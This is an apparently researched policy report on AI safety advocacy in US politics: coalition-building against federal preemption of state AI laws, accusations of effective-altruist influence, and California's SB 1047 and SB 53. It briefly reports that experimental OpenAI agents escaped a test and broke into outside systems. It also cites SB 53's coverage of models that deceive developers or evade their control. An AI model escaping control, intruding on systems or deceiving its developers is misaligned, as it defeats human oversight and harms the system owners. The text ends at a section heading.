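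In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the ten names at the top of the statement's page: the AI scientists Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell; the businessmen Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson; the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, national security adviser under Obama; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Joe Crowley, a former Democratic congressman. None of the ten is a leading figure in effective altruism. Prince Harry, Meghan, Moore and Benanti also signed.

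Max Tegmark, FLI's president and a professor at MIT, said he had written to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers without expecting them to sign. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* interpreted the presence of Bannon and Beck as an attempt by the organisers to appeal to Trump's movement. Tegmark recruited in person for FLI's next project, a declaration of AI principles released in March 2026. According to AIChief's summary of a report in The Verge, Joe Allen confirmed that Tegmark had invited him to the closed meeting in New Orleans that led to the declaration.

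Reporters mostly wrote about how odd the mix of signatories was. CBS called them "unlikely allies", Gizmodo called them "eclectic", and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) placed them "across the ideological spectrum". Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, quoted the demand in full and listed the prominent signatories. The Independent did look at the organiser's funding, but the donor it mentioned was Elon Musk.

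FLI had a different reception in 2023, when it called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* spent much of its space on longtermism and effective altruism. The new list of signatories probably helped draw attention away from those topics, because Bannon agreeing with Susan Rice is more newsworthy than FLI's philosophy. But the list can't be the only reason for the change, since these are different outlets and far more people had used AI by 2025.

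One possible EA connection went almost unnoticed. CBS mentioned that the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed, is married to Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director who has ties to effective altruism and was on the board that fired Sam Altman in 2023. Gordon-Levitt can form his own opinion about superintelligence, but a long list of celebrities gives a hostile researcher many marriages and past jobs to search for similar links.

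The first critics attacked the statement's proposal rather than its organisers. In Mowshowitz's account, the policy analyst Dean Ball objected that enforcing a prohibition would require a dangerous concentration of global power, and Sriram Krishnan, then advising the White House on AI, called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Within three weeks Sacks was blaming EA billionaires for public fear of AI, but he was criticising their funding in general.

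Opponents later applied the label to FLI. *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the America First group Bull Moose Project, lists FLI among the "front groups" of EA megadonors. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Jordan Schachtel calls FLI "another EA-funded entity" while discussing the March declaration, which Bannon and Beck also signed. Yet Schachtel allows that the two men's scepticism about AI may be genuine and says the organisers "harvested" views that already existed. Bannon and Beck thus kept some credibility even with a hostile writer, but it didn't extend to FLI.

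The signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. In FLI's press release, Chase Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Tegmark says that experts want to "ban" the race to superintelligence, while Russell says the statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Ball had asked how existing research could continue under such a rule, and a musician who signed because the statement sounded sensible is unlikely to know. Not knowing matters little for a petition, but a legislator who asks a witness the same question at a hearing will expect an answer.

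### Amy Kremer and Humans First

The choice of Kremer shows what can go wrong when a group looks for a speaker with a particular background. Two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated what became Humans First in January 2026, and the centre lent it money to start. The plan was a non-partisan movement with a left wing and a right wing, and members of the centre asked Steinhauser and others who could lead the conservative half. Steinhauser recommended Kremer, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. She had run national bus tours for the Tea Party, and he admired her ability to get people to act.

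She did bring in people whom an AI safety researcher would have struggled to reach. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed the group's letter asking the president to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release. By late July she was meeting lawmakers on Capitol Hill.

Humans First's funding quickly caused trouble. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the group had taken nothing from Dustin Moskovitz and that she didn't know who he was. That may be true, but Moskovitz's grant-maker had given the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million by early 2024, and in August Humans First still hadn't repaid its loan from the centre. Kremer wouldn't tell Transformer how large the loan was. Transformer probably wasn't trying to embarrass EA donors, since Moskovitz's grant-maker is also its main funder.

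Kremer said she hadn't known what effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier. This is a believable answer to anyone who thinks she belongs to the movement, but it also suggests that nobody had prepared her to explain where her organisation came from, even though that was the first thing critics asked.

Kremer's politics put off people on both sides. She had been a leading denier of the 2020 election result and an early promoter of the theory that Obama was born abroad. Progressives in New Jersey emailed a local organiser to say they were uneasy about joining a protest with Humans First. Free-market conservatives disliked her too. Nathan Leamer, who helps run the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, compared her to the man who led the storming of the Bastille. In April Humans First became a purely conservative group with Kremer as chair, which seems to have been partly a response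 to attacks over its EA ties. Joe Allen left because he wanted a movement outside the parties. Conservative criticism continued and may have grown.

The protesters seem to have heard few of these arguments. Most of those Transformer interviewed in New Jersey knew little about Humans First beyond its name, and had come because they didn't want a data centre nearby.

### Telling an independent voice from a hired front

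The Bull Moose Project accuses EA donors of hiring "enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship" while Democrats keep control of the money and the agenda. A legislator can check whether this accusation fits a particular speaker by asking a few questions. Allen and Kremer are useful to compare because both worked with the same group, which started with a loan.

| Question | Joe Allen | Amy Kremer |
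|---|---|---|
| Did AI concern them before the group approached? | Yes. It was already his main subject, and he was using the phrase "Humans First" by May 2025. | Unclear. Steinhauser recommended her for her skill as an organiser. |
| Have they disagreed with the people who set up the group? | Yes. He thinks "doomers" exaggerate. | To some extent. She rejected their plan for a joint movement of left and right. |
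| Who decides what they do? | He does. He left when he disliked the group's direction. | Apparently she does. The group has hired Trump campaign veterans and turned to data centres. |
| Will they say who pays? | He no longer works with the group. | Only in part. She admits there is a loan but won't give the amount. |

Allen looks independent. His opinions came first, he criticises the people he worked with, and he gave up his position over a disagreement.

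Kremer is a harder case. Schachtel's description of Humans First as a vehicle built to reach conservatives is largely right about how it began, because people at an AI safety organisation with EA funding looked for a conservative to lead half of it. The Center for AI Safety didn't respond to Transformer's questions, so outsiders can't tell how many people it considered first. But a hired front would be likely to follow the original plan, and Kremer has taken the group somewhere its founders probably didn't intend. She could remove much of the remaining doubt, which is about money, by publishing the size of the loan and its repayment terms.

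## Forming coalitions with groups that have their own stake

Teachers' unions, country singers and Republican governors want AI rules for their own reasons, and few of them have ties to effective altruism. If an AI safety group can show a legislator that all three oppose the same bill, the legislator has less reason to see the opposition as an effective altruist project. Such allies are also harder to dismiss than a spokesperson the group recruited, because they have their own members and money and can leave the coalition at any time.

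The broadest of these alliances formed to oppose federal preemption, in which a national law blocks or overrides state laws on the same matter. Technology companies want preemption because they would reasonably prefer to follow one set of rules rather than fifty. One of their trade groups counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Many people objected to the first big proposal in Congress because it would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years without putting federal rules in their place.

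### Finding a shared demand

Encode, the small non-profit that worked on California's SB 53, began in 2020 as a network of student volunteers. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of the EA movement, its founder, Sneha Revanur, said that volunteers could flood a congressional office with calls, but that this rarely led to the laws she wanted. She also doubted that she could honestly claim to speak for the public, whose opinions on AI vary and are often half-formed. Encode now looks for groups that already have a position and lets them make their own case.

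Revanur said it is easier to unite people with different goals against a common enemy than to get them to support the same thing. A singer in Nashville wants to stop AI from copying her voice, a mother whose child died after becoming attached to a chatbot wants rules for chatbots, and Encode wants AI companies to publish safety plans. They might never agree on a single bill, but they all stood to lose something from a ban on state AI laws.

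FLI, which organised the statement on superintelligence, attempted the harder task of finding positions that both left and right would support. About 90 people attended the January 2026 meeting in New Orleans that led to its March declaration, as Nguyen reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*. The guests didn't know who else was coming until they walked in and found church leaders, union officials, Bernie Sanders's allies and pro-Trump broadcasters. FLI invited nobody from the AI industry because one of its directors had noticed that companies came to dominate such meetings. The guests agreed, for example, that companies shouldn't exploit children's emotional attachment to AI for profit and that AI shouldn't have legal personhood. At least 94% of them approved each position in the declaration.

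That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because FLI chose the guests and people agree more readily on a principle than on the wording of a law. But the partners did more than sign. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, missed the meeting but helped draft the text. She told Nguyen that lawmakers would be more nervous if her union joined with churches and "some allies on the other side of the aisle". More than 900 people and 313 organisations have now signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

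### Who leads, and what nobody trades away

In the preemption fight, AI safety groups did much of the organising and had other people represent the campaign in public. One of Revanur's colleagues runs monthly calls for hundreds of allies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the lobbying group led by Brad Carson, held a press conference with at least eight Republican state lawmakers, published research on which state laws a moratorium would affect, and helped gather 25,000 petitions.

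The best-known product of this work is a letter that 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states sent to Congress on 3 June 2025. The signatories were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. Brandon Guffey, a Republican from South Carolina, and Liz Larson, a Democrat from South Dakota, signed first. The Transparency Coalition says in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* that it arranged the letter with Encode, ARI, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Common Sense, which campaigns on children and technology.

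The letter was still useful months later, when preemption returned that November. Representative Doris Matsui, who was also protesting a planned executive order, cited the 260 lawmakers as proof that opposition was "broad and bipartisan" (Matsui, 2025). An opponent would have trouble persuading anyone that 130 Republican state legislators were acting for Dustin Moskovitz.

Allies also ask for favours in return. Encode decides which to grant using what Revanur calls "bright lines", fixed limits on what it will support. When a child-safety group wants its backing for a bill, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, checks whether the bill restricts free speech too much. Revanur says partners tolerate objections because they have been through three preemption fights with Encode, and that they will phone to ask about a disputed line before assuming bad faith. She gave no example of a bill that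 Encode had turned down, so it is hard to tell how often keeping to these limits has hurt Encode.

The coalition is less firm about how much preemption it would accept. Revanur said opponents would not negotiate unless Congress offered something stronger than the existing state laws. Carson had said in June 2025 that there was "room for a debate" on overriding a targeted set of state laws as part of a federal framework. A union or a parents' group has less reason to want that debate, because such a framework might not cover its concerns.

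### The Senate vote of July 2025

The moratorium had passed the House in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, and by late June it seemed likely to pass the Senate. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican behind it, had tied it to broadband grants to satisfy the rules for budget bills. That backfired, according to Axios (2025), because opponents warned that states with AI laws could lose money from a $42 billion broadband programme as well as from the $500 million set aside for AI. Seventeen Republican governors also objected, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary.

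Cruz then agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's loudest Republican critic, to shorten it to five years and add exceptions for child safety and for a Tennessee law against AI imitations of artists' voices. The deal could have split the coalition, because if it had satisfied parents and musicians, groups worried about catastrophic risk would have had few Republican allies left. But advocates argued that a loophole would undo those protections, and Blackburn withdrew on 30 June, saying the deal could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

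Early the next morning the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. One or two senators probably decided the outcome. Hours earlier the Senate had been split roughly 50–50, until Susan Collins of Maine joined the opponents, according to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. Cruz told reporters that his compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stuck to it, PBS reported.

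Revanur says the coalition "helped us stave off, so far, federal preemption". Independent reporters confirm that the opposition was broad, but they give conservatives most of the credit for this vote. The Associated Press's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) describes a "relentless campaign" by Republican governors, lawmakers, think tanks and social groups. Nguyen's sources credit Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis, who spent 30 June urging Bannon's audience to contact their senators. Davis counted 9,000 contacts from 3,000 people, and says he also urged Trump's team to stay silent. Even FLI's head of government affairs said the defeat "basically went down the way" the two men described. But Bannon and Davis had an obvious interest in claiming the victory, and Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had changed her mind.

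Revanur also thinks that some of these allies would never have found each other without active coordination. That may be true of some, but Davis simply phoned Bannon, and more than 140 civil society groups came together through Demand Progress, a technology policy non-profit, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Encode and ARI can claim to have helped, because state lawmakers were among those whose opposition wore down support for the moratorium, but there is no good evidence that it would have passed without their help.

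### Later attempts at preemption

Since the Senate vote, Congress and the White House have tried several other ways of overriding state AI laws.

| Date | Attempt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | A block on state AI laws in the annual defence bill | Republicans dropped it |
| December 2025 | An executive order | Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" ones from some broadband money |
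| June 2026 | A draft House bill freezing state laws on AI development for three years | Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, barring new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | In November a sponsor said stronger state laws would survive |

ARI credited the defeat of the block on state AI laws to "state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions, whistleblowers", as quoted in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. This is weak evidence of the coalition's influence, because ARI was praising a coalition it had organised, and Republicans were also under pressure from members of their own party. The executive order, which Trump signed on 11 December, shows a limit of the strategy, because the coalition could frighten members of Congress but Trump didn't need their votes.

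The alliance survived a harder test with the June 2026 draft, which included something AI safety groups had long wanted. It would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A group that cared only about catastrophic risk might have accepted a three-year freeze on state laws in exchange. ARI instead helped 203 state lawmakers write a letter against the freeze. Loyalty to its allies may not have been its only reason, since another safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

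In an interview with Qureshi recorded on 26 and 28 May, Revanur told 80,000 Hours that the other side could not produce a framework that would "get anyone to peel" away from the coalition. A week later Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, signed on to the draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers whose models take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising it.

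The FRONTIER Act also exposed a weakness in the coalition. It would have blocked new state rules on frontier AI, which safety groups care about most, but musicians and many parents' groups had little to lose from it. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version, which would set a federal "floor" that states could exceed. She hasn't released the full text. Democrats had just won control of the House, which may explain the change better than lobbying does.

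### The Stanford Review's case

Critics see the same organising as evidence of a plot. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published by a conservative student newspaper at Stanford, focuses on a push to slow AI development, but Encode was also involved in that push.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped from a test and broken into outside systems. Two days later members of Congress introduced two AI bills, including the FRONTIER Act. A week after the disclosure, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement with help from two non-profits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards. Wang concludes that effective altruists had planned an effort to win public support for a slowdown and used the incident to advance it.

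There is a good argument in this. Collecting that many signatures takes preparation, and professional advocates helped. Some of the people and groups involved share donors or past employers. A legislator who came across the statement, the bills and the campaign donations separately could easily overestimate how many people had reached the same conclusion independently. This would be worth knowing even if every signatory was sincere.

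Wang's evidence of **shared funding** is uneven. Encode has funders close to EA, and Wang found them on Encode's website. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and was a director of Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Wang adds that Longview received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but FTX collapsed in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley became a director.

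The link to Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, is weaker. It rests partly on a job at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, so the job is poor evidence that he opposes it. Wang also cites Adler's donation to a super PAC that gets most of its money from Public First Action. Wang calls Public First Action "primarily funded by Anthropic", but Anthropic's known gifts make up less than half of its money.

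The article does establish ordinary coordination. Wang quotes an acknowledgement of "organizational support from two independent nonprofits" that names both groups. Trade associations do similar work for technology companies, and helping people publish a statement they agree with isn't improper. The bills fit the article's account less well. Obernolte and Trahan had released their earlier draft seven weeks before the OpenAI disclosure, so the incident can't have prompted it. Their July bill also contained a version of the preemption that Encode had spent a year fighting.

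*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Wang describes the statement as a call for the government to slow AI development, but it asked only for the means to do so, though some signatories probably wanted both. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, who would be hard to portray as controlled by Encode because OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode the year before.

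Concealment would mean hiding a tie that a legislator would want to know about. Wang traced these ties through public profiles, donation records and Encode's list of supporters, so they were public, though scattered. The preemption campaign is a better example. ARI's press release on the 2025 letter, MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, credits only the lawmakers and omits ARI's part in organising it. The Transparency Coalition disclosed ARI's role the same day, so the omission did not keep it secret, if that was even the intent. Disclosure was better for the 2026 letter, since Senator Mike Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* states that ARI helped organise and write it.

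Paying allies looks worse than helping them with a letter. The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket* reports that Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican Utah legislator, five days before he introduced an AI bill that Encode supported. The money can't have created Fiefia's interest in the subject, because he had already appeared at ARI's press conference against the moratorium, but the timing invites suspicion. Encode could have avoided that suspicion by not donating to a legislator whose bill it was about to support.

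### What the alliances cost

Catastrophic risk nearly disappeared from the 2025 debate. The 260 lawmakers wrote about children, scams aimed at the elderly, and threats to workers and artists. After the vote, Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars (Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, came closest to the safety groups' concern when she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. So senators who voted against the moratorium had not agreed to do anything about AI that escapes human control. But they preserved the states' power to act, which California used three months later when its governor signed SB 53.

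Some critics of the AI industry think the safety groups' main fear is nonsense. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf quotes the investor Roger McNamee as saying "there is no way to get to existential risks" from software that applies statistics to stored data. But concern about catastrophe can spread within a coalition. After the New Orleans meeting, the head of the Progressive Democrats of America complained to Nguyen that AI executives no longer reacted to an existential threat to humanity. He also mentioned inequality and the psychological effects of living online.

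Partners can want incompatible policies. A group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House in May 2025 that they wanted AI to accelerate "responsibly", not slow down, while PauseAI wants development to stop. Joint campaigns can also embarrass safety groups. In April 2026 The Tech Oversight Project (2026) announced that parents, environmentalists, AI safety groups and others were asking members of Congress to disavow support from AI super PACs. The campaign targeted the industry's money, but a reporter could reasonably ask the safety groups about Public First Action's anonymous donors.

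Several allies dislike effective altruism or the people associated with it. Williams, who also wants to restrain AI companies, thinks humanists should lead the effort instead. When Bannon celebrated the Senate vote, he listed Dario Amodei with Altman, Musk and Sacks as people who "do not have the best interests of our country" in mind. The declaration that FLI organised and Bannon signed warns of "an influential fringe" that advocates replacing humanity, and Dan Hendrycks says something similar about some utilitarians. The allies' dislike makes an alliance harder to manage, but it is also good evidence that they aren't working for EA donors.

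The advocates themselves face a subtler risk. Revanur warned that people in politics can become skilled at delivering a message without asking whether they believe it. An AI safety group that spends a year talking only about voice cloning and teenagers may run into this problem, and critics will find it easier to accuse the group of using its partners as a disguise.

### Whether the label stuck to the coalition

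Hardly anyone called the whole coalition effective altruists in July 2025. Cruz blamed the moratorium's defeat on China, California's governor Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups", among others. The Associated Press, Axios and Nguyen explained the defeat without mentioning EA. In November, Sacks accused EA billionaires of paying for public fear of AI, but that same month UnHerd (2025) still described the moratorium's opponents as "an unusually broad coalition", from Bannon to Newsom.

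In 2026 critics used the "effective altruist" label mostly against the organisers. The Dossier applied it to Humans First and Encode, Wang to Encode and Guidelight, and the Bull Moose Project to FLI and the Center for AI Safety. (Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* points out that the Bull Moose Project has connections of its own, including an address shared with an institute that Trump's former chief of staff oversees.) The Dossier's article on Humans First mentions unions among the declaration's signatories but does not claim that EA donors paid them. By May 2026 the Institute for Family Studies' *Could MAGA Turn Trump Against AI?* was describing "an AI safety movement within MAGA" as a serious rival to the White House's pro-technology faction.

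A coalition therefore seems to protect its members from the label better than it protects its organisers. Part of the reason may be that Republicans who joined early took little risk, since the moratorium vote came four months before Sacks's accusation and more than a year before the wider campaign of September 2026. Trahan brought her bill closer to the coalition's position three weeks after Wang's article appeared, but she is a Democrat and had little to fear from a charge aimed at conservatives. A better test would be to ask the Republican state lawmakers who signed the 2025 and 2026 letters to sign another now.

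## Rewriting frontier AI bills around transparency

Besides finding allies, AI safety advocates can change the bills they propose. A bill that makes AI companies publish their safety plans is harder to portray as the work of people who fear the end of the world than one that bans the release of dangerous models. California offers a close comparison because Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote two bills on frontier AI in successive years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

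### What each California bill required

SB 1047 would have held developers to a legal standard of care. Under SB 53, the largest developers must write, publish and follow their own safety rules. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with the full text of the signed law in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million, some firms that modify such models, and operators of large computing clusters | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
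| Before training | Cybersecurity, a written safety protocol and a testing procedure | Nothing specific |
| Before release | Test for "critical harm", take reasonable care to prevent it, and don't release the model if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a report on the model, which for large developers must summarise the risk assessments |
| Shutdown | Ability to stop the model, its training and any copies the developer controls | Nothing |
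| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None, but large developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
| Liability | Attorney general could seek damages, including punitive damages | No new liability for harm |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | Employees responsible for the risk of serious incidents |
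| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30% for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |

The maximum penalty under SB 1047 would have risen with the cost of training the model. For a model that cost $100 million to train, it would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, and for a $1 billion model it would have been ten times as much. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million however much the developer spends.

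How the bills define an incident matters more than their deadlines for reporting one. If hackers stole a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, SB 1047 would have required the developer to tell the attorney general within 72 hours. SB 53 requires the developer to report the theft only if it results in death or injury. The main exception, which developers must report even if nobody is harmed, is a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

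SB 53 keeps an important part of SB 1047. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the earlier bill's main effect would have been to make anyone who spent $100 million on a model "create, publish and abide by" safety protocols of their own choosing. SB 53 now requires this of large developers, and the attorney general can seek a fine if they break their own rules. But Mowshowitz's summary leaves out SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, the part companies had most reason to fear. A company can comply with SB 53 by writing a weak safety plan and following it faithfully, and the law relies on public embarrassment to discourage weak plans.

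### Why the design changed

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky. He also wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

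SB 53 doesn't meet Newsom's first two objections. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047, and its revenue test means its main duties apply to even fewer companies. A California Chamber of Commerce lobbyist made the same point to legislators in July 2025, according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Newsom signed the bill anyway, so he probably cared more about how much it required of companies, or about who had recommended its approach, than his veto message suggests.

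Newsom had chosen the people who recommended focusing on transparency. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that when he announced his veto of SB 1047, he also said he was working with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other researchers on rules for AI. Li, who had lobbied against the bill, led the resulting working group with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

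*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes its approach as "trust but verify". It favours public information about safety, protection for whistleblowers, outside testing and a system for reporting harm, but doesn't endorse any particular bill. SB 53 includes all of these except compulsory outside testing, and legislators cited the report in the law's opening findings.

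The group also responded to the complaint that fears of catastrophe are speculative. It argued that evidence includes modelling, experiments and history as well as harm that has already happened, since people can predict a nuclear weapon's damage without watching one explode. It then listed developments since the veto, including that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists and that Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it couldn't rule out that they were needed. Advocates could now cite an official report on these risks, one of whose leaders had opposed SB 1047. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* says the draft report's principles were surprisingly similar to the vetoed bill.

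A determined critic could still have found ties to effective altruism among the draft's outside reviewers. They included Helen Toner, who was on the OpenAI board that fired Sam Altman, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which has long had EA funding. But they also included Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for doubting predictions of AI catastrophe.

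Companies and their lobbyists had the most visible influence on the final text. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 with only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, and added the transparency rules after the working group reported in June. By September he had narrowed them in thirteen ways "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. He also dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. In doing so he sided with the Chamber of Commerce, which had complained of a "cottage industry for auditing", over the experts in the working group, who had supported independent checks.

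The documents therefore support three reasons for the change: the veto, the working group's advice, and negotiation with industry. They give much less support to the idea that Wiener was trying to escape the "effective altruist" label. Newsom doesn't mention effective altruism in his veto message, and it doesn't appear in the objections the committee recorded. The closest thing to evidence is Wiener's remark at the July hearing that SB 1047 had become "a symbol and a proxy", with both supporters and opponents describing a bigger bill than the one he had written. He may well have wanted a bill that was harder to caricature, but he could have wanted that without thinking of EA. He also needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed SB 1047.

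### How the sponsors' language changed

The bills' titles show the change most plainly. SB 1047 was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, and SB 53 is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. In April 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described a bill requiring safeguards "to prevent critical harms". In September 2025, the Assembly committee's staff called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency".

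Wiener's emphasis also shifted toward transparency. In 2024 he defended SB 1047 by stressing the danger, telling KQED that people were already trying to cause the kinds of harm it covered, such as shutting down the electric grid or building a chemical weapon. "It's not science fiction at all," he said. By July 2025 he was describing SB 53 to legislators as "a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill." In a statement quoted by The American Bazaar, he said it "strikes the right balance" between innovation and guardrails. Encode AI (2025), which co-sponsored both bills, used the working group's phrase to praise a "trust-but-verify" approach.

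These quotations exaggerate the change, because Wiener had already used moderate language in 2024. He called SB 1047 a "commonsense measure" that would hold companies to promises they had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) praised the new law's "commonsense guardrails".

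Wiener also kept talking about catastrophe. At the July hearing he said SB 53 was about "more catastrophic risks", including biological and nuclear weapons, and Diane Dixon, a Republican on the committee, replied that the word was "kind of frightening". SB 53 is more explicit than SB 1047 about the fears that critics associate with effective altruism, which suggests that Wiener was not trying to hide a fear of runaway AI. It replaces the earlier bill's term "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", and its definition separately lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". It also requires large developers to explain how they would handle a model that got around human oversight.

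### Who opposed each bill

SB 1047 had well-known opponents, and some of them blamed effective altruists for it. From the New World, a blog hostile to the bill, lists the AI researchers Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun as opponents, along with the California Democrats Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna. According to the blog, the researchers objected that the bill was unworkable. The blog itself calls the bill's supporters effective altruists, and quotes an essay in the online magazine Pirate Wires that said the Center for AI Safety and its director, Dan Hendrycks, had "drafted the bill in all but name".

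This was partly accurate, since the centre had Open Philanthropy money and co-sponsored the bill. But the same essay quotes Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the centre, as saying that it set up a lobbying group after policymakers, including Wiener, had approached it, which suggests that Wiener sought the help. The blog also says that almost everyone relevant outside effective altruism opposed SB 1047. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists the votes for the bill as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Those majorities can't have consisted of effective altruists.

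SB 53 attracted fewer opponents. When they came forward at the July hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told Wiener it was "a shorter line than we had last year". By September five business groups opposed the bill outright, and another four, including the Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet, opposed it unless Wiener made further changes. In a joint letter, three of those four criticised the revenue threshold, the risk to trade secrets, the whistleblower rules and the fines, but didn't accuse anyone of effective altruism.

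Critics could still point to the bill's ties to effective altruism. Calvin had moved from the Center for AI Safety to Encode and spoke for the bill at the hearing. Its registered supporters included the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Existential Risk Observatory, alongside labour unions and the University of California. A trade association is unlikely to attack anyone's philosophy in a letter, so comparing its letter with a magazine essay about SB 1047 exaggerates how much use of the label declined. Critics were still applying the label to Encode in 2026, though more to the organisation than to the law it had helped to pass.

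SB 53 passed with only modestly more support than SB 1047. The Senate approved the final bill 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), almost the same margin as for SB 1047. An earlier 37–0 vote was on the version without any transparency rules. In the Assembly, support rose from 48 votes for SB 1047 to the 59 for SB 53 listed in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

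The 59 included Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat who had told Wiener in July why she hadn't voted for SB 1047. She wanted him to better balance safety against the risk of driving innovation out of California, and she urged him to work with the bill's opponents and reread the governor's message. He made concessions, and she voted yes. Her vote is good evidence that rewriting a bill can change a legislator's mind, but not that the rewrite weakened the "effective altruist" label, because her objection was to the burden on companies.

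### New York and Illinois

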